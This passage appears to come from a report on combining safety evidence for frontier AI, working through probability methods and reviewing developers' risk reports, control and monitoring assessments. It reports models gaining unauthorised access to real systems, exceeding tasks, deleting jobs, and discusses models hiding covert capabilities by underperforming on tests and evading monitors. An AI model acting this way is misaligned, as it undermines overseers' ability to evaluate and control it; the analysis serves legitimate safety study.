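The assessor can narrow the range if she has reason to think that the tests do not compensate for each other's gaps. The joint miss rate is then at least the 2% expected under independence. The measurements in the previous section mostly showed more shared failures than independence predicts, so that assumption is usually reasonable unless somebody designed one test to catch what the other misses.

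This method needs only the miss rates, not a guess about overlap. The miss rates would have to come from trying each test on models with known problems, and the result depends heavily on the miss rate of the best test. If the known problems were easier to find than real ones, and the review actually misses 20%, the upper limit doubles and the model could have a 4.8% chance of being unsafe.

### A Bayesian network with a shared parent

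A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it influences. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of its parents, the facts that point to it. Two tests that depend on the same fact share a parent. Once the assessor knows that parent's state, she can treat the tests as independent, provided nothing else links them.

Suppose the red team and the reviewers work from the same written description of how an attacker would behave, and this description is wrong for 400 of the 2,000 unsafe models.

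| | Description wrong | Description right | All unsafe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| The attack misses | 240 (60%) | 160 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| The review misses these too | 72 (30%) | 8 (5%) | 80 |

The separate miss rates are still 20% and 10%, but 80 unsafe models, or 4%, now get past both tests, twice as many as if the tests were independent. The probability that the model is unsafe is 80 out of 8,080, or 1%.

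The network also shows that most of the danger comes from the description, which was wrong in 72 of the 80 cases. If outside experts corrected it for 300 of the 400 models, only about 28 unsafe models would pass both tests. The test results alone would not have revealed these errors. If the description is also wrong for a fifth of the safe models, two clean results raise the probability that it is wrong only from 20% to 20.7%.

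Bloomfield and Rushby use a network in a similar way for software testing. Testers decide whether an output is correct using an oracle, which comes from the same specification as the program. In their network, the oracle was the weak point. They report that adding a check that the specification was testable cut the chance of accepting a faulty program from 33% to 13%, though the tables in their report show a drop from about 14% to about 8%. They admit that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and think the relationships matter more than the values.

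For two tests and one shared parent, an assessor needs five numbers instead of two: how often the description is wrong, and each test's miss rate when the description is wrong and when it is right. The developer's staff know which materials the tests share, but somebody who did not write the description should judge how likely it is to be wrong. The chance that both tests miss is fairly sensitive to these numbers. If the review misses half of the unsafe models when the description is wrong and none when it is right, that chance rises from 4% to 6%, although the review's overall miss rate is still 10%. The network also leaves out any shared cause that nobody thought to include.

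### Arguments with two legs

In engineering, a multi-legged argument supports one claim by separate routes, or legs, each with its own assumptions and evidence. A British defence standard suggested basing one leg on mathematical proof and another on statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, asked how much a second leg adds to confidence in the claim.

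Littlewood and Wright's example is a safety system that should fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg of the argument assumes that the oracle is correct, and the proof leg assumes that the specification is correct. Anyone who doubts the specification should also doubt the oracle, so the two legs are not independent. Littlewood and Wright built a Bayesian network of six variables and analyzed it algebraically as well as with particular numbers. They studied the case where the tests reveal no failures and the proof succeeds. For one reasonably plausible set of beliefs, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its previous level.

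A simplified version of their approach treats each leg as conclusive if its assumption is right and worthless if it is wrong. In the running example, the attack's assumption fails for 20% of unsafe models and the review's for 10%. The assessor also has to judge how often the review's assumption fails when the attack's does. If she puts this at 30%, both tests miss 6% of unsafe models (20% × 30%), or 120 models, and the probability that the model is unsafe is 1.5%. With the attack alone it would be 4.8%, so adding the review cuts it by more than two-thirds. Adding the attack to the review would help much less, because the probability with the review alone is already only 2.4%.

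If she puts the conditional probability at 50%, the attack adds nothing to the review, because the attack then misses every unsafe model that the review misses. A second leg adds little when it is weaker than the first and tends to fail for the same reason. Littlewood and Wright mention that two legs sometimes differ only in who does the work. Using different people protects against one team's slips, but it can't help if both teams received the same wrong specification.

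The extra input is a single number, which Littlewood and Wright treat as the judgment of whoever must accept or reject the system, such as a regulator. The joint miss rate is proportional to this number, so raising the number from 10% to 50% raises the joint miss rate from 2%, its value under independence, to 10%, its worst case.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when all of its evidence is favourable. Another invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 models are unsafe, and that for a tenth of all models the testers use a standard so lax that any model passes both tests. With a sound standard, each test misses 10% of unsafe models, and the first test never fails a safe model, but the second wrongly fails 60% of safe models.

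After the first test, 190 unsafe models and all 9,000 safe ones remain, so a model that has passed has a 2.1% chance of being unsafe. After the second, 109 unsafe and 4,140 safe models remain, and the chance rises to 2.6%. Passing such a strict test is a sign that the standard was lax, which also casts doubt on the first result. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would lead to such an increase.

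### Belief functions

An assessor who says there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Belief functions distinguish these cases. The assessor divides one unit of belief into a part that supports safety, a part that supports danger and a part that she leaves uncommitted. The plausibility that the model is unsafe is the sum of the last two parts.

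*Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, by Srivastava and Mock, builds on a 1992 paper in which Srivastava and Shafer showed that auditors could read each factor of the audit risk formula as a plausibility. On that reading, an auditor who sets inherent risk at 100% means that she has found nothing yet that supports the accounts, not that the accounts are wrong.

One natural translation of the running example assigns 0.8 to safety for the clean attack and 0.9 for the clean review, leaving 0.2 and 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines the two by multiplying every part of one by every part of the other. The result is uncommitted only where both pieces of evidence are, which is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the other 0.98 supports safety. The plausibility that the model is unsafe is therefore 2%, but the belief that it is unsafe is zero. Adding the 20% prior as a third piece of evidence gives a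 0.5% probability that the model is unsafe.

These are the same figures as for independent tests, because Dempster's rule also assumes its sources are independent. Belief functions don't solve the problem of overlap, but they are useful when evidence is missing or points the other way, as the next table shows.

| Result of the review | Supports safety | Supports danger | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
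| Found nothing wrong | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Nobody carried it out | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Found worrying signs | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the bottom row, the review assigns 0.5 to danger and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. This partly contradicts the attack, so the rule discards the contradictory combinations (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) and scales up the remaining 0.6 to total 1. The 1992 paper covered only supportive evidence, and Srivastava and Mock extended the formula to mixed evidence like this.

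Dempster's rule discards contradictions, which can hide a problem. Suppose one test assigns 0.99 to safety and another assigns 0.99 to danger, each leaving 0.01 uncommitted. The rule gives about 0.5 to each side and leaves only 0.005 uncommitted, which implies that the assessor knows a great deal. A sensible person would suspect that one of the tests was broken. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have proposed many replacements for the rule without settling on one.

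Herd and colleagues use a related system, subjective logic, which has separate rules for independent and dependent evidence. It calculates belief from the numbers of favourable and unfavourable observations. With *r* favourable observations and no unfavourable ones, belief is r / (r + 2) and the rest is uncommitted. A source with 8 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones therefore gives a belief of 0.8, and one with 18 gives 0.9. If the two sources are independent, the assessor adds their counts, and the total of 26 leaves 0.07 uncommitted. If they are dependent, she averages the counts, and the average of 13 leaves 0.13 uncommitted.

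Averaging leaves 0.13 uncommitted, more than the 0.10 from the stronger source alone. This is too cautious, because a weaker test that agrees with a stronger one should not make anyone less sure. For the same two inputs, the uncommitted part is 0.02, 0.07 or 0.13 depending on the rule. An assessor who uses belief functions therefore has to choose and defend a rule, as well as get experts to judge the strength of each piece of evidence. Herd and colleagues concede that the independence assumption often fails in practice, for example when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model, and leave a proper treatment to future work.

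### Comparing the answers

| Method | What it needs besides the miss rates | Chance that both tests miss | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the miss rates | Independence | 2% | 0.5% |
| Best and worst cases | Nothing | 0% to 10% | 0% to 2.4% |
| Network with a shared parent | How often the description is wrong, and how each test then performs | 4% | 1.0% |
| Two legs | How often the review's assumption fails when the attack's does | 6% | 1.5% |
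| Belief functions, Dempster's rule | Independence, and a strength for each piece of evidence | 2% | 0.5% |

The network and the two-legged argument both follow the ordinary rules of probability, so their answers differ only because they use different guesses about the overlap. A more elaborate method still requires that guess, but it forces somebody to write it down.

All the figures in the last column also depend on the prior. If 45% of models were unsafe before testing, as in the hospital example, the answer for independent tests would be 1.6% instead of 0.5%, and the worst case would be 7.6% instead of 2.4%.

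The worst case is a sensible place to start because it is the easiest to work out. If the developer can accept a 2.4% chance that the model is unsafe, she doesn't need to study how the tests overlap. If her limit is 1%, the decision depends on the overlap, and she should find out what the tests share before relying on either 0.5% or 1.5%.

Where no data exist, experts have to supply the inputs. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking language models to play the experts, as Murray and colleagues did. Outsiders can then repeat the process more easily, but they could reproduce the same mistake.

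### The case for numbers

Verbal estimates of probability can conceal disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. An assessor can also use numbers to find the weakest part of an argument and compare the benefit of strengthening it with the cost.

They can also reveal how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

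overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a safety case concludes that the risk of a disaster is one in a million, the assessor is 95% sure that the argument is right, and the risk would be one in 100 if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so further work to reduce the one in a million would barely change the total. Readers would find this hard to see if the safety case only described confidence as "high".

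The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they look more precise than they are and can be used to silence people who know better. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers worried about how the seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that every one could give implausible results. In one example, a system counts as safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

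Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result would fall to almost nothing. They add that assessors should reject such an argument as unsound before doing any arithmetic. These replies deal with the extreme cases but are less convincing for milder ones. If an argument has 19 claims at 99% and one at 80%, an assessor might reasonably accept them all as sound, and an equally weighted average would be 98%. A developer could raise this average by splitting the strong claims into smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby call a similar example contrived because confidence in each smaller claim should change too, but this relies on the developer to adjust it honestly.

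### The case for arguing without numbers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the structure of an argument matters more. It reports what six outside reviewers found after each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. To cause such harm, the model would need both excellent stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked these abilities. Lacking either would be enough to make it unable, so this is a two-legged argument.

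The reviewers considered likelihood ratios for the test results but chose not to publish numbers, because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they rated the strength of the evidence in words. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these tests, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in real use.

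The reviewers' most important finding concerned an assumption that both legs share, that severe harm requires stealth and awareness. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error, although that is below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. If a model could cause such damage through an ordinary mistake or a single bad change, showing that it lacks both abilities would not establish that it is safe. An assessor who multiplied the doubts about the two abilities would get a reassuringly small number that leaves out the risk of accidental harm.

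Ratings in words give no clear way to work out an overall rating. Two pieces of weak evidence might together be moderate or still weak, depending on how much they overlap. The reviewers did not reach an overall level of confidence, which they thought would have little value while the argument still had unresolved gaps.

One compromise, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), is to count the doubts raised about an argument and report how many the developer has resolved, such as nine out of ten. This avoids inventing probabilities, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. It can also make a developer who searches hard for problems look worse than one who stops early.

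*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates that classify the claims, arguments and evidence in an AI safety case. Reviewers should look for missing steps in an argument before anyone calculates confidence in it, and these templates can help them do so.

Bloomfield and Rushby start with logic, then turn to doubts, and leave numbers until last, which seems the right way to combine the two approaches. Perhaps few AI safety cases are ready for the numerical stage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example for a company called RobotCorp, adapted in part from Google DeepMind's argument. It replaces the undefined term "severe harm" with a numerical threshold, but concludes that the case is still too immature for anyone to calculate confidence in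 it.

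## How developers reach an overall judgment

Developers have to decide what to release even when nobody can calculate how confident they should be. Anthropic publishes its reasoning at unusual length. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had on July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

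Anthropic assesses the risks from misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most formal and the easiest to compare with an audit. A simpler version from February 2026 is a good place to start.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the company concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage meant that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic mainly tried to show that the model did not consistently pursue dangerous goals. It made three claims:

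- Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with such goals.
- Its assessment of this model, which included simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings and monitoring of pilot use, found no evidence of them.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

Anthropic thought none of these was enough alone. Together they give an assessor a prior, a clean test result and a miss rate, which are enough to calculate the probability that the model has dangerous goals. If the prior were 10% and a model with dangerous goals could hide them 10% of the time, that probability would be 1.1%. If it could hide them half the time, the probability would be 5.3%.

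The prior rested partly on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5, which many people had used without seeing signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic warned that this reasoning works only if the new model was trained similarly and is not far more capable. Anthropic also acknowledged that a model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid getting caught, but considered this very unlikely at present. Opus 4.5's clean record is weaker evidence if models can hide their goals, so the prior, like the miss rate, depends on how well they can do so.

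Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 to check whether its training tasks rewarded the pursuit of power. Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 100, and apart from a few where the scoring failed, no task scored above 18. This method can check many tasks with little effort, but any incentive that Opus 4.5 tends to miss would have stayed in its successor's training.

### Misalignment risk as a sum of products

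By August, Anthropic had defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, minus whatever its safeguards prevent. It divided this risk into three types. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be severe and appear across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would also be severe, but appear only in conditions so narrow that tests could plausibly miss it.

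As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company then splits the risk from each type into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Would somebody prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
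| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Included in Claim 4 | Low, allowing for its probability (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The total is the sum of these three products and two other risks. Anthropic argues in Claim 7 that it has considered enough of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and in Claim 8 that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

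The first two factors together resemble inherent risk, although they also include the severity of the harm, which the audit formula leaves out. The third factor is control risk. Anthropic has no separate factor for detection risk because "unknown" misalignment already means misalignment that its tests have missed.

The probability of unknown misalignment is therefore a posterior, like the one Leslie calculated. Suppose there was a 5% chance that training had produced severe, pervasive misalignment, and a 20% chance that Anthropic's assessment would miss it. After a clean assessment, the chance of such misalignment would be about 1%. Multiplying that 1% by the 20% detection risk would count the assessment twice. Known misalignment is more like a small error that an auditor has found and left in the accounts because it is immaterial.

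Anthropic is rightly less confident that somebody would prevent harm from pervasive misalignment than from the other two types. A model with undetected pervasive misalignment has passed the alignment assessment, so it is probably better than most at escaping notice. The estimate of the third factor has to account for this, just as the PCAOB defines the risk in each audit test by what the earlier checks have missed.

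Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat likely" is too optimistic, because a company that has not detected a problem is unlikely to have dealt with it. This objection is strong for safeguards that rely on somebody noticing a problem, but weaker for those that limit what any model can do, such as a closed test environment.

Part of Anthropic's case for Claim 5 is that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so somebody would probably catch it. If a model tries 20 times and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that somebody notices at least one is 88%. But the attempts would probably resemble each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the monitors cannot recognise this kind of behaviour at all, and that they otherwise have an independent 14.3% chance of noticing each attempt. The average is still 10% per attempt, but the chance of noticing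 at least one falls to 67%.

### One claim behind several factors

In Claim 1, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's methods for assessing and controlling them. This claim does not appear in the table, but many of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic's main evidence is that the models did badly on tests of the skills this would take, such as disguising their actions and working through a problem without writing down the reasoning.

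If Claim 1 is right, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, so the probability of severe misalignment is low. The expected harm is also low, because known misbehaviour is unlikely to be worse than it looks. A harmful attempt is unlikely to succeed, because staff are likely to notice it in time to stop it. If Claim 1 is wrong, all three factors rise. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that Claim 1 could be wrong, and it accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

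To see how much this matters, put harm on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a catastrophe. Suppose that each of the three factors is 0.1 if Claim 1 holds and 0.7 if it fails, and that it has a 5% chance of failing. (Anthropic gives no such numbers, so these are invented.)

| | Chance | Product of the three factors | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 holds | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
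| Claim 1 fails | 5% | 34.3% | 1.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.8% |

An assessor who looked at each factor separately would find that it averages 0.13. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2%, about an eighth of the true figure. Claim 1 is a common cause, like the shared weaknesses that let an unsafe model pass every test.

About 95% of the risk in this example comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is wrong. If Anthropic halved all three factors that apply when the claim holds, the total risk would fall only from 1.81% to 1.73%. Halving the chance that the claim is wrong would cut the total to 0.96%.

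Claim 1 is hard to test, because a model with strong covert capabilities could use them to do badly on the tests on purpose. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has these capabilities, and the tests miss 10% of the models that do. If the model does badly, the chance falls to 2.4%. Now suppose half the models with these capabilities would hide them. The tests then miss 55% of such models (the half that hide them, plus a tenth of the rest), and the chance falls only to 12%. With the same three factors as before, the total risk would be 4.2% instead of 0.9%.

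Anthropic also asked Claude to review the whole assessment and published the result. Mowshowitz reports that Claude raised a concern, which he shares, that Anthropic may have trained its models to do well on its alignment assessment without making them equally well behaved elsewhere. Criticism from Claude deserves more weight than praise would, because a Claude model that shared the blind spots of the models under review would probably approve the assessment whether or not it was sound.

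### Whether anyone would have noticed

Even if a model cannot hide what it does, someone still has to review its behavior to find problems. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had connected them by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Mowshowitz objects that the company searched only after similar events at OpenAI, and asks how it can be sure it would notice something worse.

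The search also overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

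That is more reassuring than the first search, but finding all four known incidents is weak evidence about the miss rate. The miss rate could still be as high as 53%, by the method behind the rule of three. The four cases are also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them and they all happened in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic could learn more by planting varied simulated incidents and counting how many the search finds.

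### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of a different incident. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These were repeated runs of one challenge under unusual conditions, so the 21% rate does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it chose the new rating.

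Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, describes the increase as a precaution that Anthropic does not think its formal reasoning requires.

A developer can reasonably raise its risk rating without changing its argument, because the overall risk also depends on whether the argument is right. For example, if the risk is 0.1% when the argument is right and 5% when it is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives an overall risk of about 0.2% when there is a 2% chance that the argument is wrong. If a surprising incident raises that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 0.6%, although the risk if the argument is right is still 0.1%. So "low" may be more than a precaution: it may be Anthropic's best estimate once it allows for mistakes in its own reasoning.

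Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low". In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one source. If both ratings use the same scale, the overall risk is at least "low". Anthropic may have used the word more loosely in Claim 8, but Mowshowitz points out that the ratings do not seem to have strict definitions.

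### What "low" means without a number

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said the new Risk Reports would "quantify risk" (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), but the reports still give their overall ratings in words.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
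| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the first rating, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the third. The main rating stayed the same from February to April even though the risk rose. It changed between April and August, but readers cannot tell whether the risk rose by more or less than it had from February to April. An increase from 0.9% to 1.1% might move a model into a new category, while a larger one from 0.1% to 0.9% might not.

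The ratings may also have changed in which harms they cover. In February, Anthropic's rating for Opus 4.6 included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz reads the August rating as excluding honest mistakes. If that reading is correct, the rating rose while covering fewer kinds of harm, and the two ratings are not directly comparable. Outside reviewers had found a similar gap in Google DeepMind's safety case, which left out severe harm caused by accident.

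It can also be hard to tell a mistake from misalignment. In one incident Anthropic disclosed, an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Verbal estimates are even harder to use in a formula that multiplies them. Suppose two readers agree with Anthropic that expected harm is "low" and that somebody is "likely" to prevent it. One takes these to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a risk of 2%. The other takes them to mean 1% and 95%, which leaves 0.05%. Both readings fit the words, but the second gives a fortieth of the risk.

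A developer could define each word it uses to rate risk as a range of probabilities. "Very low", for example, could mean less than one chance in 1,000 over the next year. Readers could then see whether a rating had changed because the evidence was worse or because the risk had been close to the boundary. They could also check the ratings against what happened later, at least for harms common enough to count. There are good reasons to prefer ranges to exact figures. For example, Anthropic says its staff disagree about how likely the feared consequences of automated R&D are, and a single number would hide that disagreement.

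### A filter and its log

In August, Anthropic also changed one of its February ratings. It now thinks the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons was "low" in February rather than "very low".

The reason was that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the August report. About 50,000 people had access, vetted only by the firms that hired them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the staff who review such cases.

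One setting made both the filters and the review fail on all of this traffic for eleven months. An assessor might have given the filters a 10% chance of failing and the review a 10% chance of missing the failure, then multiplied these to get a 1% chance that both would fail. The auditing rule against relying on untested controls would have helped, provided the tests covered contractors as well as ordinary users.

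Anthropic later used an AI classifier to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate red-teaming, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. The company also argues that someone would need weeks of repeated help to make such a weapon, which such a search should be more likely to catch than a single exchange. There may well have been no harm, but the February rating was still too favourable because it relied on a safeguard that was not working for a large group of users.

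### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. METR had an unredacted copy of the report and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. It also relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The lack of visible incidents in the weeks after release is legitimate evidence of safety, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. Its strength depends on how soon an unsafe model would cause a visible incident. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the model was unsafe, and a 40% chance that an unsafe model would have caused a visible incident within those weeks. Seeing no incident lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 3.1%. If an unsafe model would have waited for a better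 opportunity, and so had only a 5% chance of causing an incident in that time, the chance that the model is unsafe falls only to 4.8%.

METR was more critical of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

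Even if all 16 respondents had been a random sample of a large staff and had given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. The main weakness is that colleagues who use the same model for similar work may all misjudge it in the same way, and a bigger survey would not have fixed that. METR's criticism does not mean that the risk was high, because a conclusion can be correct even when the evidence for it is poor. But with poor evidence, a developer cannot know at the time whether the conclusion is correct.

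By August, Anthropic said it was less confident about R&D than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test cannot show whether the latest one is slightly better or far better. So Anthropic also used a harder set of its own past research problems, excluding those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

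METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (November 2026) draws on much more evidence, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

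These two findings are compatible, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger. Anthropic is most worried about a much larger acceleration, in which a year of research has the same effect as increasing computing resources at least a thousandfold. A developer that reported only the overall rating would leave out the warning, which is probably more useful for deciding what to do next.

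Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can look for gaps in the reasoning, such as the dependence on Claim 1, but they cannot check whether Anthropic has described its tests and safeguards correctly. A reader of the February report, for example, would not have discovered that the contractors' filters were off.

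### How other developers decide

Google DeepMind assesses a model's safeguards only if the model reaches at least one of its critical capability levels. This saves work on weak models, but the decision about a model that reaches none then rests on capability tests alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and that the tests miss it 37% of the time, as in the earlier example of weak elicitation. If the tests don't find the ability, there is still an 8.5% chance that the model has it, and nobody will have checked whether its safeguards are adequate.

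OpenAI has moved towards separate decisions at each stage and has introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The review before release can use records of what the model did when staff used it, which the earlier review could not. Later reviewers who only reread the original test results add much less, because they are likely to repeat the earlier reviewers' mistakes.

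Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them widely. Mowshowitz notes that this review is much shorter than the one before public release and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, Anthropic partly made up for this by first allowing limited use in places with better controls, a sensible way to collect evidence while reducing the damage if the first judgment is wrong.

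The records are useful only if the monitoring works. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which is good evidence that assessors need to test control risk rather than assume it is low.

Developers also have to decide what to do when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios. In February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It wrote the sabotage report partly so that its case for safety would not depend on the threshold alone.

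Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If its rule is to add safeguards when a crossing is more likely than not, it doesn't add them. If its rule is to add them unless it is 95% sure that the model has not crossed, it does. Two developers with the same evidence and the same probabilities could therefore make opposite decisions. A developer should choose its rule before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that allows the release.

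## What outside auditors can add

A second assessor lowers the chance of a wrong judgment only if she can notice something that the first one missed or preferred not to mention. METR had extensive internal data for one of its reviews of Anthropic's August report, but only the report itself for another, so the two reviews could not have caught all the same mistakes, even though both came from outside the company.

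### Independence of interest and of evidence

People use "independent" to mean two things. An assessor has independence of interest if she loses nothing by reporting bad news, which depends on who pays her, who can replace her and who decides what to publish. She has independence of evidence if her conclusion is based on data, tests and access that the developer did not choose for her. An assessor can have either kind without the other. A government agency that only reads a developer's report has no stake in the launch, but all its evidence comes from the developer. A consultant who depends on the developer for her income might still run entirely new tests.

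In the hospital example, 640 of 1,000 models passed the tests and 90 of those were unsafe. Suppose the developer's own staff ran those tests. For 30 of the 90, the results contained a warning sign that the staff misread, and for the other 60, the tests did not reveal the problem. An outside reviewer who reads only the developer's results can find the misread warnings but cannot identify the other 60 unsafe models. If she spots 80% of the warnings, she catches 24 unsafe models and 66 remain.

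Suppose 90 unsafe models have passed a developer's tests. If the developer assumes that an outside auditor's tests miss 20% of unsafe models, it would expect only 18 of the 90 to pass hers too. That estimate requires her tests to fail for reasons unrelated to why the developer's tests fail. The two sets of tests could instead share a weakness. For instance, if 30 of the 90 models behave well whenever anyone tests them, all 30 would pass the auditor's tests as well.

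| What the outside reviewer does | Unsafe models that still pass | Probability that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 14% |
| Reads the developer's results | 66 | 11% |
| Runs her own tests, but 30 models behave well in any test | 42 | 7.1% |
| Runs her own tests, which fail independently | 18 | 3.2% |

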